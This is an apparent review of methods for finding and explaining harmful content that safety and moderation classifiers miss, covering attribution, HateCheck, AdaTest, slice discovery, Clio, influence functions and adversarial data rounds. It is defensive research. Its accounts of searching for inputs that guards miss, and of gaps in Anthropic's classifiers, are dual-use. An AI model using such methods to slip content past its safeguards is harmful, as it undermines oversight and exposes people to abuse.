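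Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined how often attribution helps to explain language models' mistakes on standard benchmarks. They did not study safety classifiers, but their question has the same form as "why safe rather than harmful?". For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token in the model's answer and an alternative that would have put the answer right. They then attributed the difference between the two logits to the words of the input:

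$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token})$$

Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes this difference backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. A word with a positive share favoured the wrong token.

The failures came from versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, or 4 billion for the agent tasks. The researchers could use only a minority of them:

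| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

On every benchmark except EvalPlus, the main obstacle was finding a token that would have made the answer correct. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" avoids this problem because the right token is known in advance.

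The paper's detailed analysis covers 57 failures in instruction following, mathematics and programming. Attribution to the input words gave a clue to the cause in 34 of them (60%). For the other 23, the researchers also traced how the difference built up from layer to layer, which explained some failures but left many of the mathematical errors unexplained. The paper describes the 57 as all the usable failures from these three benchmarks, but its percentages imply about 145, so the 60% may not apply to the rest.

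The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" had not counted against writing one in that model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. A developer could similarly compare a guard that misses a message with one that catches it, to see which words only the second guard responds to.

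Deciding whether an attribution counted as a clue required judgement, and two annotators at first agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 programming failures.

Tan and colleagues also ran a form of deletion test on 60 failures. They masked the highest-ranked words one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This always succeeded and took 1.7 words on average. A simpler method based on gradients took 3.7 words and succeeded 97% of the time. But they did not try masking random words, and a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may output another. The perfect success rate also suggests that the test is too easy. People found no clue in 40% of the failures in the detailed analysis, so the 60 masked cases probably included some that the attributions did not explain.

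### Do explanations help people notice errors?

A correct explanation is of little use if people can't recognise a fault from it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal in the image, and the researchers warned one group of participants about such signals. These are the median ratings:

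| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty classifiers, but only those who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject them. A developer investigating a miss often doesn't know which cue to look for, like the participants who had no warning. When Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV only with legitimate concepts, its scores did not distinguish faulty classifiers from sound ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals.

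Written explanations can make people less critical. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), groups of 25 people judged whether a language model's answers were correct, with a bonus for each right judgement. Those who saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards accepted more answers as correct. False trust, measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was especially high for one type of explanation. A moderator who reads a guard's rationale for a "safe" verdict might be persuaded in the same way, though the study did not involve moderation.

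In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw no explanation for a third of the posts, the rule that the post supposedly broke for another third, and labels on the words that broke it for the rest. The labels saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, while the rule saved none. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the 10% of posts that broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation. The study also simulated errors in which the system flagged harmless posts, but none in which it passed harmful ones.

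A larger experiment suggests that people correct an AI system's errors more often if they see arguments on both sides. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the decisions of 450 members of the public in Germany, who reported illegal posts and chose the law each one broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 46.0% of the first group and 74.0% of the second still chose the right one. These percentages cover all the AI's errors and give an odds ratio of about 3.3. The paper's reported odds ratio of 10.96 applies to wrong suggestions that were close to the right answer.

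When the AI was right, the group that saw a single suggestion (86.7% correct) did about as well as the group that saw arguments on both sides (82.0%), but the second group was slower, with a median decision time of 236 seconds compared with 204. The arguments may not fully explain the difference in accuracy, because the interface highlighted a law in advance only for the single-suggestion group.

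Sekwenz and colleagues tested errors about which law a post broke, not harmful posts that a classifier had labelled safe. To test explanations of misses, researchers could give moderators a mix of harmful and harmless posts that a classifier had passed. Some moderators would see only the verdict, some the classifier's reason for it, and others the strongest argument for each verdict. The researchers could then compare how many harmful posts each group caught and how many harmless ones it wrongly removed.

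## How does one explained miss lead to others?

When a classifier flags a harmless message, the sender may complain or a moderator may notice the error. Usually nobody reviews the messages it passes, and reading a random sample of them turns up very few misses. If a share $\pi$ of all messages is harmful and the classifier's recall is $r$, the expected number of misses in $N$ random messages is

$$N\,\pi\,(1-r).$$

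If 0.1% of messages are harmful and the classifier's recall is 80%, a sample of 10,000 messages will contain about 10 harmful ones, of which the classifier will miss about 2. The sample has a 14% chance of containing no misses. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless messages to be harmful, they will report about 100 false misses along with the 2 real ones.

An explanation can direct the search to a slice, a describable group of inputs on which the classifier errs more often than average. If 5% of the messages in a slice are misses, 10,000 of them contain 500 misses, and the same reviewers would wrongly label only about 95 others as misses. But misses make up only 0.02% of all traffic in this example, so a slice with 5% misses can be at most 0.4% of the traffic, and a developer would have to search at least 2.5 million messages to collect 10,000 from it.

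### Turning an explanation into a search

Suppose a developer has tested edits of "The office is so much nicer on the days you stay at home" and concluded that the classifier misses contempt when the writer praises someone's absence. The developer can then look for similar misses in five steps:

1. Write a general description, such as "The message praises a situation because a particular person is absent."
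2. Retrieve messages that fit the description, or write new ones.
3. Have people label them as harmful or harmless without seeing the classifier's verdicts.
4. Compare the classifier's miss rate on the harmful ones with its miss rate on a control group.
5. Refine the description, or drop it if the miss rates are about the same.

People must be able to apply the description without knowing the classifier's verdict, which rules out "contempt that is too subtle for the classifier". *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives similar rules for grouping failures of AI systems. Its rules exclude vague labels such as "confusion" and count two failures as different kinds if preventing one would not prevent the other. A misspelled insult and praise for someone's absence therefore belong in different slices, because a spelling corrector would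 help only with the insult.

The control group is necessary because a slice can contain many misses simply because it contains a lot of harm:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{slice}) = P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{slice})\,(1 - r_{\text{slice}})$$

If 25% of the messages in a slice are harmful and the classifier catches 80% of them, 5% of the messages are misses. The figure is also 5% if only 6.25% are harmful and the classifier catches 20% of them. Both slices are good places to look for misses, but the classifier seems to have a particular weakness only in the second.

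For the office example, a suitable control group would be messages that openly express contempt for a colleague. If the classifier misses 45 of 60 harmful messages in the slice (75%) and 9 of 60 in the control group (15%), the description captures a real weakness. If the classifier misses 75% of both, it misses contempt for colleagues in general, and the developer should widen the description.

The best way to retrieve messages depends on the explanation. If the classifier missed an unusual name for a group, a keyword search may be enough. Veiled contempt has no fixed vocabulary, so the developer needs to search by meaning. If the classifier lacks a concept, Nejadgholi and colleagues' Degree of Explicitness can rank messages. A search by influence can look for messages whose classification was affected by the same training examples. For images, *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*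 (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that takes a user's written description of a group of images and retrieves matching ones from a large public collection for the user to label.

### Functional tests

If there are too few real messages to retrieve, the developer can write a functional test, a set of inputs with known labels that checks one ability. *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea from software engineering. In the paper's user study, people using its tool, CheckList, found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

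In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech. They listed 59 abilities, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, wrote a test for each, and produced most of the test sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five judging each sentence. They then removed 22 sentences with doubtful labels and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

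Eleven of the 29 tests contain harmless sentences that each differ only slightly from a hateful one. For example, the tests pair a sentence expressing love for immigrants with one expressing hatred for them. The researchers tested two BERT classifiers, trained on the Davidson and Founta data, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, with the five tests of altered spelling combined.

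| Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: openly stated hatred | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hateful: implied contempt | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hateful: slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hateful: altered spelling | 56.7 | 47.1 | 76.4 | 13.3 |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Harmless: hateful statement negated | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
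| Harmless: hate quoted to condemn it | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| All harmless sentences | 64.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 13.4 |

The harmless sentences show that high recall can be misleading. Perspective caught nearly all the openly stated hatred, but it also flagged 96.2% of sentences stating, for example, that no member of a group deserves to die. It was probably reacting to harsh words near a group's name rather than to the sentence's meaning. SiftNinja flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences than of the hateful ones. It caught half of the hateful sentences with slurs but almost none of those with openly stated hatred, so it seems to rely mainly on slurs.

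Because the templates change only the group's name, they can also show whether the name explains a miss. The classifier trained on the Davidson data classified 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. At most 109 of the 421 sentences about each group are harmless, so the classifier missed more than half of the hateful ones about women. A developer who found one such miss could therefore expect many more.

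Good results on a test suite are less informative than bad ones, because a classifier that passes a test lacks one particular weakness but may have others. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power". They left humour out of their test suite because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, but humour was common among the misses that Kumar and colleagues examined.

HateCheck covers only single English texts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), native speakers wrote the 36,582 test cases.

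### Extending a failing test with a language model

Writing variations by hand is slow, and people tend to repeat themselves. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, which uses a language model to write most of them. The user starts with a few examples on one topic. AdaTest prompts GPT-3 with about seven of them to generate 25 to 150 more. It runs these through the classifier, ranks them by how badly the classifier fails, and shows the user the worst failures. The user keeps the valid ones, and the next round starts from those.

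For a harmful message, the failure score could be its distance below the threshold, $\tau - F(x)$. Each round then tends to produce messages that the classifier misses by a wider margin. In an example from Ribeiro and Lundberg, a classifier of positive and negative reviews gave "This is not good" a 0% probability of being positive, but after a few rounds the user had found "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier gave 94%.

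Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In another experiment, 24 people without technical training tested Perspective and found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a simpler tool. However, they were looking for harmless political statements that Perspective flagged, so the failures they found were false positives. They also always used AdaTest second, and Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for up to a 2.5-fold improvement.

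The participants wrote some statements from their own political perspective and some from the opposing one. Other people who held the perspective a statement expressed were half as likely to accept it as something they might post if its writer did not share that perspective. A developer looking for missed abuse of a particular group should therefore involve members of that group.

AdaTest deliberately selects failures, so a 90% miss rate among its saved examples would not show how often the classifier misses that kind of message. To estimate that, the developer has to collect a fresh set of messages of that kind and label them before running the classifier.

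An AdaTest search can also end too early. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) re-examines a model that AdaTest users had repaired until new failures became hard to find. Its tool, CoDev, compares the model with a small one trained on a single concept and generates examples on which the two disagree. These examples revealed about five more categories of failure for each of six concepts.

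Repairs can also create new errors. One team in Ribeiro and Lundberg's study had a classifier that finds tasks in emails, and it missed passive sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week". After the team corrected this, the classifier wrongly flagged "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task. The team found the new error in another round of testing and corrected it too.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, a version of AdaTest that gives users more control over the search by letting them tell the language model what to write. One expert testing a sentiment classifier asked for negative sentences that included positive words, which is a direct way to look for masked cues. Users can also mark a result "Not sure", which keeps disputed labels separate from clear failures. In the main study,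 participants found failures on 26 topics in two commercial systems.

### Grouping misses automatically

A developer may have hundreds of misses but an explanation for only a few of them. Slice discovery methods sort errors into groups, and some also describe each group in words. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. These networks learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. They often err on patients without a drain because that cue is absent.

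Domino first converts images and candidate phrases into embeddings that can be compared with each other. It then looks for groups whose members have similar embeddings $z_i$, the same true label $y_i$ and the same verdict $\hat{y}_i$, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $S_j$ is the $j$-th group, and a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the label and verdict. Finally, Domino describes each group with the phrase whose embedding $t$ gives the highest value of

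$$t \cdot (\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}),$$

where $\bar{z}_{\text{slice}}$ is the group's average embedding and $\bar{z}_{\text{class}}$ is the average for its most common class.

The highest-scoring phrase describes something more typical of the group than of the class. If the group lacks a cue, the lowest-scoring phrases may be more useful. "Chest drain" should be among them for the missed patients, since their X-rays show fewer drains than other X-rays of collapsed lungs. Eyuboglu and colleagues use only the highest-scoring phrases.

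Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday images, its first choice of description was correct for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on their type. The tests covered photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but not text. They warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security.

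On photographs, searching for the slices worked considerably better with embeddings from general-purpose models than with the classifier's own activations. The difference was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue such as the drain, probably because a classifier has to represent a cue to rely on it. A text classifier that does not represent veiled contempt is unlikely to group messages that contain it, so a developer should take the embeddings from another model.

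Text slices without a shared vocabulary may be harder to find. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognise which toxic comments belonged to a slice, repeatedly adding labels for the comments with the least certain predictions. A few hundred labels were enough for slices about women or Christians. For slices defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, one common set-up improved recognition little with fewer than 1,000 labels. The best set-up recognised the disagreement slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels. These slices were known in advance, so the experiment did not test whether the model could discover an unknown one.

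Two newer methods make the descriptions more precise. *ProbeLLM* (2026) pairs failures at the edge of a group with the most similar inputs that the model handled correctly, then prompts a language model to describe the failures using these contrasts. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description only if it covers every failure in the group and excludes the most similar failures outside it. It then tests the description on withheld failures. Both papers study general-purpose models or agents, but the same checks would work for a guard model's misses.

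A description can still be wrong about the cause. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) acknowledges that models can write plausible but incorrect explanations, and that different methods may group the same failures differently. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids some of this guesswork by using classifiers that first predict named concepts and then compute the verdict from them, so any systematic error must start with the concept predictions. The method works only with classifiers built this way.

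### Comparing conversations with flags

Anthropic has used automatic grouping to look for misses in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A language model summarises each conversation, a clustering program groups similar summaries, and a language model titles each cluster. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Researchers checked Anthropic's safety classifiers by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratings account for about half of the variation in flag rates. Clusters with high ratings but few flags probably contain misses.

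The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's policy prohibits. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of these conversations may have been allowed, so the percentages don't measure recall. If only half of the role-play conversations broke the policy and all the flags were correct, recall would be 62%. The researchers also treated another model's ratings as correct.

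Clio shows where misses are concentrated but does not explain them. To find out why the classifiers miss harmful content in translation requests, a developer could submit a missed passage without the request to translate it. If the classifiers then flag it, the request caused the miss. If they don't, the developer could try an English version, since the classifiers may do worse in the other language.

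Clio is less suited to rare or subtle misses. At the base rates assumed earlier, 100,000 conversations would contain about 20 misses, which would be hard to notice if they were spread over many clusters. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio's summaries can miss sarcasm, so a veiled insult that got past the classifier may look harmless in the summary too.

In 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study Claude conversations through the same system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate harm, partly because the prompts favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. It suggests allowing the answer "nothing notable", so that the model does not have to name a problem where there is none, or clustering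 only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. Clustering only flagged conversations can reveal misses only if the separate classifier flags harm that the one under test passes.

### Finding misses with unknown causes

A search for inputs that praise someone's absence will not find a threat in an unfamiliar dialect. To find misses with new causes, developers need signals that do not depend on the explanations they already have.

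User reports are one such signal, but they depend on who sees the content. The target of an insult on a social network can report it, but a person who makes a harmful request in a private conversation with a chatbot has little reason to. Companies can pay outsiders to look for failures instead. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include such a "bug bounty" for vulnerabilities in its classifier systems.

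Random review does not depend on reports, but it requires large samples. If reviewers read 10,000 messages and find no misses, misses could still make up about 3 in 10,000 messages, at 95% confidence. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, the classifier's recall could then be as low as 70%.

A second classifier can make the review much more efficient. At the rates assumed earlier, the first classifier misses 200 harmful messages in a million. Suppose a second classifier flags 160 of these, along with about 10,000 harmless messages that the first one passed. Reviewers who read only the messages that the first classifier passed and the second flagged will find about 157 misses per 10,000 messages, compared with 2 per 10,000 in a random sample. If the second classifier shares the first one's weakness and flags only 20 of the 200, they will find about 20 per 10,000. A shared weakness is a realistic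 concern, since every guard that Karne tested missed more requests when the wording was indirect.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) presents a method for finding groups of text on which two language models perform differently. It was designed for text generation, where it is often unclear which output is wrong. Comparing two safety classifiers in a similar way could suggest new slices before anyone labels the messages.

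A second model can also check traffic that no filter has blocked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of its safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result depends on Claude Sonnet 5's recall. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag would help to check that.

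Two independent signals can also provide a rough estimate of how many misses remain. If one signal finds $n_1$ misses, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose user reports reveal 40 misses and a second classifier reveals 60, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 200, of which 88 are known and 112 are undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both signals mainly pick up the same obvious cases, and there may be some abuse that neither will ever find.

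## Does correcting the training data close the gap, and at what cost?

A classifier may miss veiled insults because its training data contains too few of them, or because annotators labelled some of them harmless. Correcting the data usually raises recall, but it can also make the classifier flag harmless messages that resemble the insults it missed. Developers can avoid retraining by rewriting a guard model's written policy or by lowering the threshold for flagging.

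### Tracing a miss to training examples

Suppose a classifier fails to flag "The office is so much nicer on the days you stay at home". To find the training examples responsible, a developer could remove each example in turn, retrain the classifier and see whether its output changes. With 100,000 examples, that would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

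They use the loss $L$, which is high when the classifier gives the labelled verdict a low probability. Let $t$ be a training example with label $y_t$, and let $m$ be the miss. The developer gives $m$ the wrong label "safe", because the aim is to find out what led to that verdict. The influence of $t$ on $m$ is

$$I(t,m) = \nabla_\theta L(m,\text{safe})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(t,y_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive result means that giving $t$ more weight in training would make the classifier more confident in the wrong verdict.

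For a BERT classifier with 110 million parameters, $H$ has about 12 quadrillion entries, so programs can only approximate its inverse. The cheaper gradient product leaves the Hessian out and adds up the results for $k$ copies of the classifier saved during training:

$$G(t,m) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i; t,y_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i; m,\text{safe})$$

A training step on $t$ with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(t)$, so it changes the loss on $m$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(t)\cdot\nabla L(m)$. If the dot product is positive, learning from $t$ made the miss more likely.

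A simple case shows which examples get high scores. Suppose training changes only the weights $w$ of the last step, $F = w\cdot r + b$, where $r$ is the representation of the message. For a training example labelled "safe", each term of the sum is then

$$\sigma(F_t)\,\sigma(F_m)\;(r_t\cdot r_m).$$

A training example labeled "safe" ranks high if its representation resembles that of the missed input and the classifier gives it a relatively high probability of being harmful. If two examples are equally similar to the missed input, but the classifier gives one a 30% probability of being harmful and the other 2%, the first has 15 times the influence.

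Both methods give only estimates. According to Lee and colleagues, gradient-based methods poorly predict the effect of removing a training example, and influence functions assume a convex loss, which language models rarely have.

### Perspective's veiled misses

*Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2020) used these methods to find offensive posts that Perspective had not flagged. Perspective's training data is secret, so Han and Tsvetkov trained a BERT classifier (the student) to imitate its classifications of posts from SBIC.

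The student's training set contained 2,000 openly offensive posts, 8,000 harmless ones and 2,000 veiled offences. Annotators considered the veiled offences offensive, but Perspective scored them no higher on average than random Reddit posts, so they were labelled harmless. The student learned the same error, catching only 1.2% of veiled offences in testing, though it caught 97.2% of openly offensive posts and passed 99.6% of harmless ones.

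The researchers used 100 other veiled offences as known misses and ranked the 10,000 harmless-labelled training posts by their average influence on these misses. They also tried ranking the posts by similarity of representation and by training loss, which requires no known misses. They then retrained the student on two versions of the data. In the first, they corrected only the wrong labels among the top 2,000 posts, which in practice requires people to read them all. In the second, they changed all 2,000 labels to "offensive" without reading the posts.

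| Ranking | Veiled offences in the top 2,000 | Wrong labels corrected: veiled offences caught (%) | Wrong labels corrected: harmless posts passed (%) | All 2,000 flipped: veiled offences caught (%) | All 2,000 flipped: harmless posts passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 570 | 16.9 | 98.7 | 29.9 | 85.4 |
| Training loss | 775 | 26.7 | 98.2 | 41.5 | 85.2 |
| Influence function | 806 | 28.0 | 98.7 | 41.7 | 87.5 |
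| Gradient product | 961 | 37.5 | 97.6 | 51.1 | 87.6 |

A random selection would have contained about 400 veiled offences. When the researchers corrected every label in the training set, the student still missed 24.0% of veiled offences, and it flagged 5.2% of harmless posts, up from 0.4% before the correction.

To compare the costs, let $\pi$ be the share of posts that are veiled offences. For each additional veiled offence it catches, a repaired classifier wrongly flags

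$$\frac{\text{rise in false-alarm rate}}{\text{rise in recall}}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

additional harmless posts. If $\pi$ is 0.1%, this comes to about 55 posts after correcting the wrong labels that the gradient product found, 64 after correcting all labels, and 240 after flipping the top 2,000. Reading the posts before changing their labels cuts the cost by more than three-quarters.

Flipping labels without reading the posts would be even worse in most real data, where veiled offences are rarer. In this experiment, a fifth of the posts labelled harmless were veiled offences. Ranking by the gradient product put 48% of these in the top 2,000, along with 13% of the truly harmless posts. If only 1% were veiled offences and the ranking selected the same share of each group, it would select about 27 harmless posts for every veiled offence.

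The ranking seems to be better at finding doubtful labels than at explaining a particular miss. The choice of known misses evidently mattered little, since the gradient product still found about 962 veiled offences with each of five different sets of only 20 misses. Similarity alone can also be misleading. For a known miss that demeaned women, it selected a harmless question about sexual harassment.

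The experiment also doesn't show which examples in Perspective's own training data caused its misses, because the researchers studied only the student. The two models may have learned the same weakness from different examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which studies language models that become misaligned after training on bad advice, found that the most influential examples differed from model to model, and found no convincing account of what those examples had in common.

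### Later work on data attribution

Newer studies have tested data attribution on larger models, mostly chatbots. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones, trained chatbots on the mixture, and ranked the training examples with several methods. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plain similarity of representations scored 0.989. LESS, a refined gradient method, scored 0.627, and a simple gradient product scored 0.371.

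Similarity therefore did best here, although it did worst in Han and Tsvetkov's experiment. This may be because Jiao and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a representation, while Han and Tsvetkov used a plain dot product. The unsafe examples may also have been easier to recognise than veiled offences.

When the harmless examples included refusals of harmful requests, scores fell sharply for Similarity (to 0.585) and LESS (to 0.372), because both ranked many of the refusals as unsafe. The score for the guard model WildGuard barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. But a guard model can detect only the kinds of harm it already recognises, so a developer can't rely on it to find the examples that cause its own misses.

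A classifier needs harmless examples that resemble abuse to learn the difference. If a developer correcting the training data mistakes these examples for harmful ones and deletes or relabels them, the classifier learns to flag similar harmless text.

Accidental label errors are easier to find than systematic ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks examples by their influence on themselves, which is high when a label conflicts with the rest of the data. The method detected labels that the researchers had changed at random. But if annotators consistently label veiled contempt as harmless, the wrong labels are consistent with one another, and the method may miss them.

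*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) examined the ten training images that contributed most to a particular error. All ten were mislabeled for handwritten digits, but only three were for chest X-rays, where 20% of the training labels were wrong. The paper describes this as significant, but ten images drawn at random from the X-ray set would include three or more wrong labels about 32% of the time.

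In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) applied the gradient product to the training data of a video guard model. They kept a training video only if its average influence on correctly labelled videos of the same category was positive and its average influence on all the validation videos was not negative. This left 48,000 of about 130,000 videos. They report that their guard outperformed others trained on much more data, but it also has a new design and learns from written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filtering.

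Having a language model relabel the whole training set can make misses more common. In *Protect* (2025), a larger model changed about 21% of the labels in a guard's training data, mostly from violation to acceptable. These changes may well have been correct, but training on them would tend to make a guard flag fewer inputs.

### Deleting examples close to the misses

In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) tried to make BERT classifiers better at detecting implicit hate. They wrote 500 test messages with GPT-4o, found the ones each classifier got wrong, and looked for similar training examples labelled with the wrong verdict. They deleted the 10 or 20 most similar examples for each error, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

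The paper reports recall and F1 on samples that were half harmful and half harmless. Its F1 values seem to be averaged in a way that makes them equal to accuracy. One classifier, for instance, has a recall of 0.064 and an F1 of 0.512. With that recall, F1 for the harmful class couldn't exceed 0.12, and the average for the two classes couldn't exceed 0.40. If $A$ is accuracy and $R$ is recall, the share of harmless texts flagged is

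$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1 + R - 2A.$$

The table applies this to tests on the other general collections of harmful speech. The figures for implicit hate are averages over three specialised collections.

| Training data | Examples deleted | Implicit hate caught, before → after | Harmless texts flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 49% | 9% → 56% | 3% → 21% |
| Davidson | 6% | 47% → 76% | 31% → 50% |
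| Founta | 28% | 36% → 52% | 21% → 29% |
| HateXplain | 12% | 57% → 65% | 30% → 32% |

Some of the texts labelled harmless may be veiled abuse, so the true number of false alarms may be lower. Still, false alarms rose along with recall for all four classifiers. Lowering the threshold would have a similar effect, but the study doesn't compare the method with that or with deleting random examples labelled harmless. The researchers also chose how many times to repeat the process by looking at the results, which probably makes the gains look larger.

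When a language model paraphrased all 51,000 harmful training examples into implicit hate, BERT failed to learn from the new data. Paraphrasing only the examples close to the errors improved recall on implicit hate. This suggests that a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than many, although the full set may have contained too much implicit hate for a small model to learn from.

### Rounds of hard cases

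In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write messages to fool a hate-speech classifier. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those messages and had the annotators try to fool the new version. Four rounds produced 41,255 messages.

In the first round, the annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier. For the second, the researchers gave them a list of 22 difficulties known from earlier research. From then on, half the messages were small edits of others that changed the correct label, such as replacing an ethnic group with the local council. These pairs address masked and absent cues and also show the classifier where harmless text begins.

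Later rounds of retraining greatly reduced false alarms. After the first round, the classifier got 91% of HateCheck's hateful sentences right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before retraining. After three rounds, it got 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones right. The researchers warn that the list of difficulties overlaps with the weaknesses HateCheck tests, so the result may make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

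Their tests on each round's messages show how far the improvement carried over to new material. The scores are F1 averaged over the two classes.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
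| Older datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Adding the first round doubled the score on similar messages but didn't improve the score on messages from rounds 3 and 4, which annotators based on real hateful content. Adding the second round raised both scores by about 14 points. A developer who tests a repair only on messages like those used to make it could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

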